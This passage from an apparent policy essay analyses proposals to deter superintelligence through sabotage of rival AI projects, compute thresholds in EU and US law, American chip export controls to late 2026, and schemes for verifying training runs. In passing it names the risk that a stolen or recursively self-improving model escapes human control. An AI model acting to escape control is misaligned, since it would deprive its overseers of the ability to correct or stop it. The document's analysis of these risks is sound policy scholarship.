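| The rival threatens heavy retaliation | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 15 | No |

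The technology influences all four quantities, but the last two changes need no new technology. In the model, sabotage also either succeeds completely or fails, whereas real sabotage would usually delay a project. A year's delay is very valuable to a state that is six months behind and can use the year to catch up, but much less valuable to one with no serious AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

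An attack that makes sense for the attacker may still fail to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, objected that a state which gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme the enemy destroys, so it may as well try. In the same invented numbers, if the leader values a decisive advantage at 100 and has a 0.3 chance of getting it, the project is worth 30 to it. An even chance of sabotage halves that to 15. The threat then changes the leader's decision only if the project costs between 15 and 30. Below that range the leader goes ahead anyway, and above it the leader would never have started. AI also earns money along the way, which lowers the real cost of continuing.

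Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats aimed specifically at recursion would encourage that state to choose safer methods. It would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. These benefits would be real, but slowing a race and making it less dangerous is a more modest achievement than persuading states not to seek superintelligence.

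### No explosion to detect

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Rehman contrasts superintelligence with the first Soviet bomb, which left radioactive debris that American aircraft found. Even with that evidence, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that their monopoly was over. A superintelligent AI would leave no debris, and governments might take a long time to agree that one existed, especially if its abilities did not resemble human intelligence. Rehman adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek recently surprised Americans with how cheaply it had built a capable model, so they had evidently misjudged a rival's progress even when much less was at stake. The difficulty of observing progress is also Jason Ross Arnold's main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers. Hendrycks edits that magazine,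 his centre funds it, and it also published his reply with Khoja.

Without a visible threshold, it is hard to draw a line that a rival must not cross. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney, two analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compare the problem to slicing a salami. If the United States advances a little at a time, no single step clearly justifies an attack. Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks it is generally harder to deter a state from developing military AI than from using it in a particular way. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) points out that, to deter development, a government would have to describe a capability that does not exist yet and name reliable signs that a rival was close to it. If everyone expects the capability to bring an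 enormous advantage, no available threat may be enough. But Lonergan allows that a credible threat to chips, power supplies and data centres could affect a rival's calculations.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the red line is intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They argue that other states would clearly be justified in disrupting it. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Courts likewise enforce laws that use vague words such as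 "reasonable".

The comparison with cyberattacks helps the proposal less than its proponents think, because everybody notices when a power grid fails, but outsiders cannot see how much of a company's research its AIs do on their own. That is also a matter of degree. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of this automation have arguably begun, because so much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents. A rival would have to pick a point between this early stage and full automation, and depend on spies to report when the developer had passed it.

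Spies and analysts make mistakes even about physical objects. Biddle (2026), relaying CNN's reporting in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that an American military analyst used a language model in the spring of 2026 to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. A boarding party could have checked the cargo by opening the containers, but a training run can't be inspected that way, so a government that suspected a recursion would have fewer ways to discover its error before acting. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to a premature attack, but they attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence and say that MAIM's transparency measures would reduce it.

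### Weights that survive the data centre

A missile can destroy a data centre without destroying the model. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training, and a copy in another building lets them resume from the last save once they have enough chips. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere. It could also spread the work over many sites from the start, so that no single target mattered. The main technical difference from an attack on a uranium plant is that the plant's equipment and material are most of what its owner has.

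Hendrycks and Khoja do not deal directly with surviving weights. Their best answer is probably that weights do nothing without hardware, which is expensive and slow to replace. The strength of this answer depends on how much hardware a recursion needs. The invented model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so running 10,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each would take 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If each chip delivered 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, about 1,000 chips would be enough, and a state could hide those fairly easily. A model twenty times larger would need about 20,000. AI researchers, human or artificial, also have to test their ideas by training models, which could take far more chips than running the copies. A strike on the largest data centres might therefore slow a recursion considerably, but it would not be certain to stop it.

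Copying can also help the weaker side. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model, which would let it keep up even if its own industry could not. An unsigned commenter on their essay replies that theft is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. If so, a state that fears falling behind has a much less provocative option than sabotage. But theft does not reduce the other danger, that a model might escape control, because a second country would then have such a model.

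### Escalation

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a state would carry out its threat. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, protecting its data centres and concealing its progress. In doing so, it would refuse the mutual vulnerability that MAIM needs. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without well-understood red lines.

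Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics confuse the dangers of MAIM with the dangers of the AI race. In their view, a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and sabotage is self-defence. They compare sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike Iran, however, China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either of them going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

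Kluth's Bloomberg Opinion column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* borrows an image from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling. Two enemies stand in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to light one, because both would burn, but either can behave in a way that makes an accident more likely. A threat of limited sabotage between nuclear powers would frighten the other side in much the same way, because nobody knows where the exchange would stop.

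The milder forms of sabotage are supposed to keep this danger small, since corrupting a training run is far less likely to start a war than firing a missile. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that AI might make surveillance and computer security good enough to defeat covert sabotage. Deterrence would then depend entirely on threats to fire missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable.

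Hendrycks and Khoja reject comparisons with the conditions for nuclear deterrence, because MAD works by retaliation and MAIM by pre-emption. Sabotage does not need to survive a first strike, and they say it can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. Their argument is only partly convincing. Lonergan, following Schelling, explains that a deterrent threat must also reassure a state that it can expect to escape punishment if it complies. A government whose training runs keep failing for no known reason does not know whom to reassure, or whether stopping would help.

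The leader could also offer reassurance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how American policymakers could convince rivals that the United States would not use an AI-enabled advantage to trample them. Its case does not require complete trust, since a modest increase in a rival's confidence might be enough to keep it from starting a preventive war. In the illustrative model, greater confidence would reduce L, the loss the rival fears. If L fell from 100 to 60, the expected benefit of an attack would fall from 15 to 9, and the rival would hold back.

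### How decisive is a lead?

All the reasons for sabotage except loss of control depend on the leader's advantage being decisive. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would be. In the spring of 2025 they estimated that China was about six months behind the United States and that both were advancing at a pace others could adapt to. They also thought nuclear powers could probably protect enough of their arsenals to retaliate, regardless of who led in AI. Rendall and his co-authors cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

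Rehman expects the contest between hiding and finding to speed up without ending. Better sensors might pick up a submarine's faint wake, but AI could also steer underwater drones that imitate submarines, or insert false images into a satellite feed. The strategist Edward Geist calls AI used in this way a "fog of war machine". Rehman also agrees with Ding that even a very powerful AI might spread slowly.

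Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap measured in months could become enormous during a recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and argue that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong. Companies that need investors have an interest in making such claims, though this does not make the claims false. But a government that attacks a nuclear power because of a forecast also risks its own security.

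Their answers on speed are also hard to reconcile. As they said in reply to Abecassis, a recursion that takes months or years gives rivals time to interrupt it. But it also gives rivals time to steal the results or start their own. A recursion that takes two weeks might be decisive, but nobody could organise a response. MAIM works best at a pace between these, when rivals have time to stop a recursion but it is still fast enough to be worth stopping. AI may develop at such a pace, but nothing in the technology guarantees it.

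### What governments said in 2026

Donald Trump has announced a bid for dominance in AI, which an American president might be expected to avoid if states already lived under MAIM. When a reporter asked him on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece hostile to him. In November 2025 he had signed an executive order that compared the urgency of the country's AI effort to that of the Manhattan Project. In both, he treated China as a competitor to outrun, and neither suggests that his administration expects China to attack American data centres if the United States gets too far ahead.

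Rendall and his co-authors think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into doing so. They also suspect that leaders will tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it. If that is right, preventive war is less likely for now, but so is the deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, because a government that does not believe in superintelligence will not expect anyone to fight over it.

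Theorists who expect the winner of the race to take nearly everything disagree about what a state should do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of such a race, in which haste raises the risk of a catastrophe for everyone. It concludes that racing is still the only rational strategy, because each player considers only its own share of the damage. An advance agreement to give the loser a large enough share of the winnings would remove the incentive to race. Hendrycks and his co-authors assume a similar prize but recommend restraint, because they expect the state that is behind to sabotage the leader's project before it succeeds.

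Public statements cannot show whether any government is preparing to act on this logic, because covert sabotage depends on secrecy. Evidence of preparations would also be ambiguous because, as Hendrycks and Khoja observe, intelligence agencies spy on rival technology and prepare ways to disrupt it even when little is at stake. If American investigators found Chinese malware in a data centre's cooling system, they would still not know whether China meant to enforce a limit on AI or was preparing for a war over Taiwan.

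## AI chips, data centres and compute thresholds

The plan to deter superintelligence by sabotage relies on data centres being too large and hot to hide, and on their chips being hard to replace. Other people draw different conclusions from the same facts. Some think states could use them to verify a treaty, some want the United States to keep the best chips away from China without signing any agreement, and some expect any attempt to control AI to fail. They agree about most of the engineering, so their disagreement is a good test of how much of the policy question the engineering can settle.

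### Opposite conclusions from the same facts

Vaynman and Volpe ended their study of weapons technologies by predicting that AI will fall in the dead zone, where cheating is hard to detect and inspections reveal too much. A military AI system will probably look like its civilian counterpart because the difference lies in the code, and an inspector would need access to its inner workings to tell them apart. Armed forces and companies will also use AI for so many other purposes that a government will fear allowing even a limited look at its algorithms. They recommend rules on conduct instead, as they do for other technologies in the dead zone.

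*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the idea of distinguishability, or how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones, to each stage in the life of a general-purpose model. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, finds that the two are hard to tell apart at nearly every stage. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis, for example, could also help army medics decide whom to treat first. Of the inputs to a model, he considers compute the most promising for distinguishing the uses, though he adds that the same chips can simulate the climate or a military campaign.

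Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They say states compete over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and conclude that "None of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings". Yet they want the United States to deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them and access to them through the cloud. They disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the part containing the claim about inspections, and that they edited it.

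Advocates of compute governance, or regulating AI through the chips it runs on, are more hopeful. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It cites an estimate that in 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres of the size used to train GPT-4. Whoever holds a chip can also stop others from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. Anyone can count chips and look up their speed, and very few companies make them. The paper infers that governments could use chips to see who is developing AI, influence who gets to develop it, and enforce rules.

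| Technical fact | Conclusion drawn from it | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| One model can do civilian and military work with no visible change | Treaties on AI will fail (Vaynman and Volpe; Dodge and Hochberg) | The treaty has to separate military from civilian use |
| A few firms make the best chips | The United States should deny them to China (Dodge and Hochberg) | Allies cooperate, and China cannot soon make its own |
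| A few firms make the best chips | States can track new chips and verify limits (Sastry and colleagues) | Rival governments want limits and accept monitoring |
| The largest training runs need thousands of chips | Regulators can watch for dangerous models (Sastry and colleagues) | Dangerous models continue to need large training runs |

Vaynman and Volpe's forecast makes sense for a treaty that bans military AI and permits civilian AI. But a treaty could instead limit every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal committee wanted to bar national governments from running certain nuclear plants, even for electricity. Inspectors would then have to distinguish large training runs from other work, such as answering customers' questions, which may be easier than distinguishing an army's model from a bank's. The drawback is that civilian developers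 would also have to obey the limit. The other half of the forecast still applies, because one data centre may serve banks, laboratories and armed forces, and a monitor could learn about all of them.

Dodge and Hochberg cite leaks in today's export controls as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty, yet they call for stricter controls on the same trade. These positions are less contradictory than they look, because a supplier can refuse to sell a chip without the customer's consent and without knowing what the customer does with earlier ones. But a government that wants to deny chips to China has to count them, find out where they are and learn who is renting them. If better policing can stop those leaks for an embargo, it would also help a treaty, although a treaty would have to cover chips that China makes itself. Their more serious argument is that China would sign an agreement and cheat,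 as Germany did after Versailles. They may be right, but this argument isn't specific to AI, since it would also apply to a treaty on warships.

Sastry and his co-authors also leave a gap, because governments worry about what a model can do, and compute measures that only indirectly. The paper acknowledges that some specialised models are dangerous with little compute, that copies of a finished model can run on relatively few chips, and that careless monitoring could threaten privacy or concentrate power. Its claim is strongest for the largest training runs, as long as those runs keep producing the models that worry governments most.

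### Why so few companies make the chips

In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers, and Samsung made the rest, according to Sastry et al. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build. Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. It originally designed its GPUs for video games. Any fast enough chip can do the multiplications in a neural network, so the mathematics doesn't require this concentration of suppliers.

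Physics partly explains why advanced chip production is concentrated in a few companies. ASML's machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which air and glass absorb, so it must travel through a vacuum and bounce off exceptionally smooth mirrors. Developing these machines took decades and billions of dollars. A factory that uses them costs tens of billions more, and few companies can sell enough chips to recover that. About two dozen firms made the most advanced processors in the early 2000s, but by 2020 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still trying to.

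Governments had more influence over which firms survived and where. Taiwan's government put up nearly half of TSMC's original capital in 1987. In the late 1990s the United States let ASML join a research programme on extreme ultraviolet light that drew on American national laboratories, while officials were reluctant to admit its Japanese rivals. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML sell the resulting machines to China. Different decisions could have led to a Japanese supplier, or to two suppliers in countries that disagreed about export controls.

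Policy can also preserve or erode the concentration. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Barnett of Mechanize) calls it an asset for governments. He wants states to restrict exports of chip-making machines and to steer small customers towards renting chips in large data centres instead of buying them. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon find a way to make advanced chips without huge factories. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and say that only good policy would extend it to ten.

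Using a chokepoint gives the other side a reason to get around it. Huawei already sells AI chips made in China with older equipment, though they don't match Nvidia's best. China wanted to make its own chips well before the United States cut it off, so nobody can say how much the controls have sped this up. But the embargo and the treaty proposals both depend on a concentration of chipmaking that governments helped to create and could lose, which makes that concentration a poor basis for claims about what AI itself allows states to do.

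### Thresholds in law

Because compute can be counted, legislators have used it as a rule of thumb for which models deserve attention. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add a smaller model that is equally capable.

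A company cannot avoid the compute threshold by splitting training into stages, because the total includes the compute used for generating synthetic training data and for fine-tuning, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* explains. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Very few will use that much, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute in the main training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

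The usual threshold in the United States is 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report training runs above it to the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A 2025 California law uses the same threshold to determine which developers must publish their safety plans. When Biden signed his order, no known model had used that much compute, but GPT-4 had probably passed the European threshold, which is ten times lower. The difference came from a choice about how many developers to burden, and neither government claimed that models become dangerous at its threshold.

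These laws do not prohibit anything if the developer meets the required duties. Proposed treaties are much stricter and vary even more from one to another. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would have states ban training above a set amount of compute. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, proposes the lowest threshold. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in about a week at full speed. DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded the proposed limit. MIRI set the limit so low partly to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms.

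### How a threshold erodes

A number in a statute stays the same while developers learn to do more with less. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r every year, a capability that needs C₀ today will need

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

after t years. The table starts with a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
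|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

If the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls 3-fold a year, a legislature can more or less keep up by revising its threshold every two years. If it falls 60-fold a year, no threshold would be of much use, because in two years a developer with 16 chips could build in three weeks what only the largest companies can build now.

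Researchers have proposed all of these rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year, from a 2024 study. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is about 6-fold. Anson Ho, who collected the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found that their ranges stretched from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own best guess is about 10-fold, and he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, though he says his answer might vary from day to day.

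The highest row comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average across the levels gives 60-fold a year, but the median of the same data gives 16-fold. Both methods are reasonable, so the almost fourfold gap between them shows that the data are thin. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and each benchmark stops being informative once most models do well on it. MIRI forecast 20-fold progress for the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

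The cause of the improvement matters to a regulator as much as the rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern designs with older ones at different scales. According to Ho's account of the results, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP, far beyond any of the experiments, gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. If that pattern holds, much of the measured progress benefited developers who were scaling up anyway. Someone restricted to small training runs would gain less, and a compute threshold would erode more slowly than the averages suggest.

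Better data is the other likely cause. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. In one early example, the small model kept 97 per cent of the original's ability with 3 per cent of the compute. But somebody must first train the large model and let others use it. Some of the erosion therefore results from what the leading companies build and sell, and it would probably slow if they all stopped at the same limit.

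The largest training runs grow about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. A fixed compute threshold will therefore cover more and more models as ordinary developers reach it, while capabilities that once required more compute than the threshold will become available with less. A government should keep raising the threshold if it wants to regulate only the leading models, and keep lowering it if it fears a particular capability. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, but the Commission would first have to decide which of these two aims to pursue.

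### More thinking, and training in pieces

Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason through a problem at length, or attempt it many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model had to answer at once, but only 10²⁴ if it could use much more compute for each answer. None of the threshold rules the paper reviews attaches any duty to inference.

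How much this matters depends on how many problems someone needs to solve. If the invented model with 100 billion parameters tries a hard problem 100 times and writes 100,000 tokens on each attempt, it uses 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One chip delivering 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could do that in under three hours. A million such problems a day would occupy more than 100,000 chips, and an operation of that size is as visible as a large training run. Longer inference therefore helps a criminal or a spy with one important question stay under a threshold more than it helps a country that wants to automate its research in secret. Barnett similarly says that dangerous amounts of inference may be possible only on clusters that governments already monitor.

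Distributed training is a more direct way around a limit on cluster size. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, so they have to be close together and have very fast connections. Newer methods let several groups of chips, perhaps in different cities, each train their own copy of the model for many steps before averaging the changes over an ordinary network. If a treaty exempted clusters of up to 16 H100s, and each chip delivered 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, one exempt cluster could do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Five could reach MIRI's limit in the same time, and 50 could reach the European threshold, if spreading out the work didn't reduce efficiency. It does, but major AI companies keep publishing ways to reduce the loss.

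Barnett suggests limiting the memory of exempt clusters, reducing their maximum size further, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. Each of these measures is more intrusive than the threshold it protects. He also expects any restraint lasting more than a few months to require limits on research into better algorithms and regular interviews with researchers. The NSA hoped for similar limits on cryptographers in the 1970s but did not get them. There are few frontier AI researchers, though, so it would be easier to notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project.

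### American chip controls to late 2026

The United States has tested the policy of denial since October 2022, when it stopped exporting chips to China that exceeded certain limits on computing speed and on how fast they exchange data. Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that exchanged data more slowly, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on some of them. In October 2023 the United States extended the rule to cover those chips too.

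American policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales of AI chips to most of the world. In April the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. In May it abandoned the Diffusion Rule two days before the rule was due to take effect. That summer it allowed H20 sales again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 for 25 per cent. The chips were as easy to count and withhold in December as in April, but officials disagreed about whether to deny Chinese developers chips or keep them dependent on American ones.

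Smugglers meanwhile took advantage of chips being small and valuable. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the manufacturers Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted chips would end up. In June, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for an American think tank that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024. The width of that range suggests that chips are poorly tracked once a distributor has sold them. Sastry and his co-authors are right that a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but smugglers can evidently hide a shipment of a few hundred.

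Renting was an easier way to get chips, and much of it was legal. The controls covered only the export of chips, so a Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia over the internet. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents that found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. The technology did not prevent the government from restricting this access, since a cloud company knows who pays for its chips and can cut those customers off. But until late 2026 Washington did not require cloud companies to do so.

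On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on data centres abroad. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). These are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

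The main provision requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will give companies from China, Russia and about 20 other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. That many chips would perform almost 10²⁵ FLOP in a year if each ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Data-centre operators must also investigate who owns their customers.

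Four months after Dodge and Hochberg wrote that chip time could not be inspected or capped, the Trump administration capped it and told companies to check who uses it. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly reply that an operator in Malaysia will obey because it wants more American chips, while a Chinese state data centre has no such reason. But that means the obstacle is a lack of leverage over China.

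The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), so its results are still unknown. A customer could try to evade it by renting from several unconnected data centres or hiding behind a shell company. Enforcement has been weak so far. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Singh adds that the Commerce Department had decided not to put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

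The controls have hindered Chinese developers, who would not otherwise rent computing power abroad and buy chips from smugglers. But they have not stopped companies such as DeepSeek from training models nearly as capable as the best American ones. Nobody knows how good those models would have been with unlimited chips, so supporters and opponents of the controls can both easily claim to be right.

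### A US-China agreement on declared training runs

Denying a rival chips requires cooperation from suppliers, while a treaty requires it from the rival. Daley proposes a fairly modest model agreement under which the United States and China would have to announce in advance every training run that exceeds a set amount of compute on the chips it covers. They could train whatever they liked, provided that they declared it and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would aim to prevent nasty surprises for both governments.

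Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would have to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A joint technical secretariat would receive a narrow set of reports on chip use and compare them with lists of chips and other evidence. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for a limited visit. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Other countries that host chips would have to cooperate too, but Daley leaves them out to keep the model simple.

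Daley assumes, without trying to show it, that both governments want the warning. This requires that neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If the leader believes, as Hendrycks and his co-authors do, that a few months' advantage could be decisive, it gains from surprise and has little reason to announce anything. The two governments would then reach no agreement, even with the same data centres and monitoring equipment.

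Even if they do, he argues, better monitoring can make agreement harder. Software that finds a hidden training run in records of chip use can also extract secrets from those records. It might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computing is, or how quickly it could mobilise chips in a war. A government also has to consider what a rival could learn from stored records with future analytical tools. It will therefore hand over less, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home can use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access.

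An example with invented numbers shows when this happens. Suppose each type of record adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catching a violation and reveals 4 units of secrets. The monitor insists on a 60 per cent chance, and the monitored side will reveal at most 30 units. They can settle on six or seven types of record. Now suppose better software raises the figures to 12 points and 8 units. The monitor needs five types of record, but the monitored side will hand over only three, so the agreement fails. If both figures had doubled, three types would have satisfied both sides.

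Better monitoring therefore narrows the room for agreement only when its ability to uncover secrets improves faster than its ability to catch cheating, or when people respond by demanding a higher standard of proof. Daley gives good reasons to expect this, but no measurements. Governments can also influence the balance between uncovering secrets and catching cheating. Daley wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", which means that the inspected country can verify that only evidence of compliance leaves the building. In the example, a filter that cut the secrets uncovered from 8 units to 5 would make an agreement possible again, with five or six types of record.

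Daley also proposes that scientists from both countries test the equipment, and ways of evading it, before negotiators take up fixed positions. He thinks they would have to work much faster than the seismologists who prepared for the test-ban treaty. He regards training compute as a temporary measure because models can gain new abilities from longer inference without another training run. Monitoring also needs to detect a forbidden run before the developer finishes and copies the model, because nobody can verify afterwards that every copy is gone.

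### What chip-based monitoring can do so far

Much of this equipment exists only as prototypes and demonstrations, and Barnett says it must become robust enough to withstand attacks by a state. Checking a chip's location is among the simpler tasks. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers using a secret key stored inside it. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and it has to travel both ways. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out Beijing. The method fails if somebody extracts the key, and it does not show what the chip is computing.

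Checking the work is harder. Under one proposal, the operator records a digital fingerprint of the weights at regular intervals during training. Inspectors then repeat a random sample of stretches on a machine that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. If the operator has falsified one stretch in 20, inspectors who repeat 50 have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified stretch. Their machine would have to handle the weights and training data without leaking them, which is Daley's problem of filterability again. He cites recent work that reduced such leakage in six narrow tasks, but calls it a conjecture that anything similar would work against a hostile state.

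These checks don't cover undeclared chips. Tracking new chips is feasible while only a handful of factories make them, but finding those already sold is much harder. Governments also may not want to reveal how many chips are in military data centres. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that distrustful rivals can accept intrusive inspections of sensitive sites. Satellite photographs, electricity use and sales records could reduce uncertainty about undeclared chips without an inspection.

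If two governments distrusted all the sophisticated verification methods, they could still switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm that the power was disconnected. A shutdown would be far easier to verify than a limit on training, because inspectors would not need to know what the chips had been doing. It would also end every civilian service that ran on them.

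## Open-weight models that anyone can copy and modify

Chip controls and compute thresholds mostly affect a model before its developer finishes it. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them easily and exactly, and neither the developer nor a government can take the copies back. But the developer must first decide to publish, and a copy does nothing until somebody runs it. A state could therefore try to influence either step, although many people conclude that it can only ban open-weight models or live with whatever follows.

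### Plutonium and files

Controls on nuclear material depend on weighing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. The operator reports what the plant held at the start of a period, what arrived, what left and what remains, and inspectors check the figures. The amount missing is

M = starting stock + receipts − shipments − final stock

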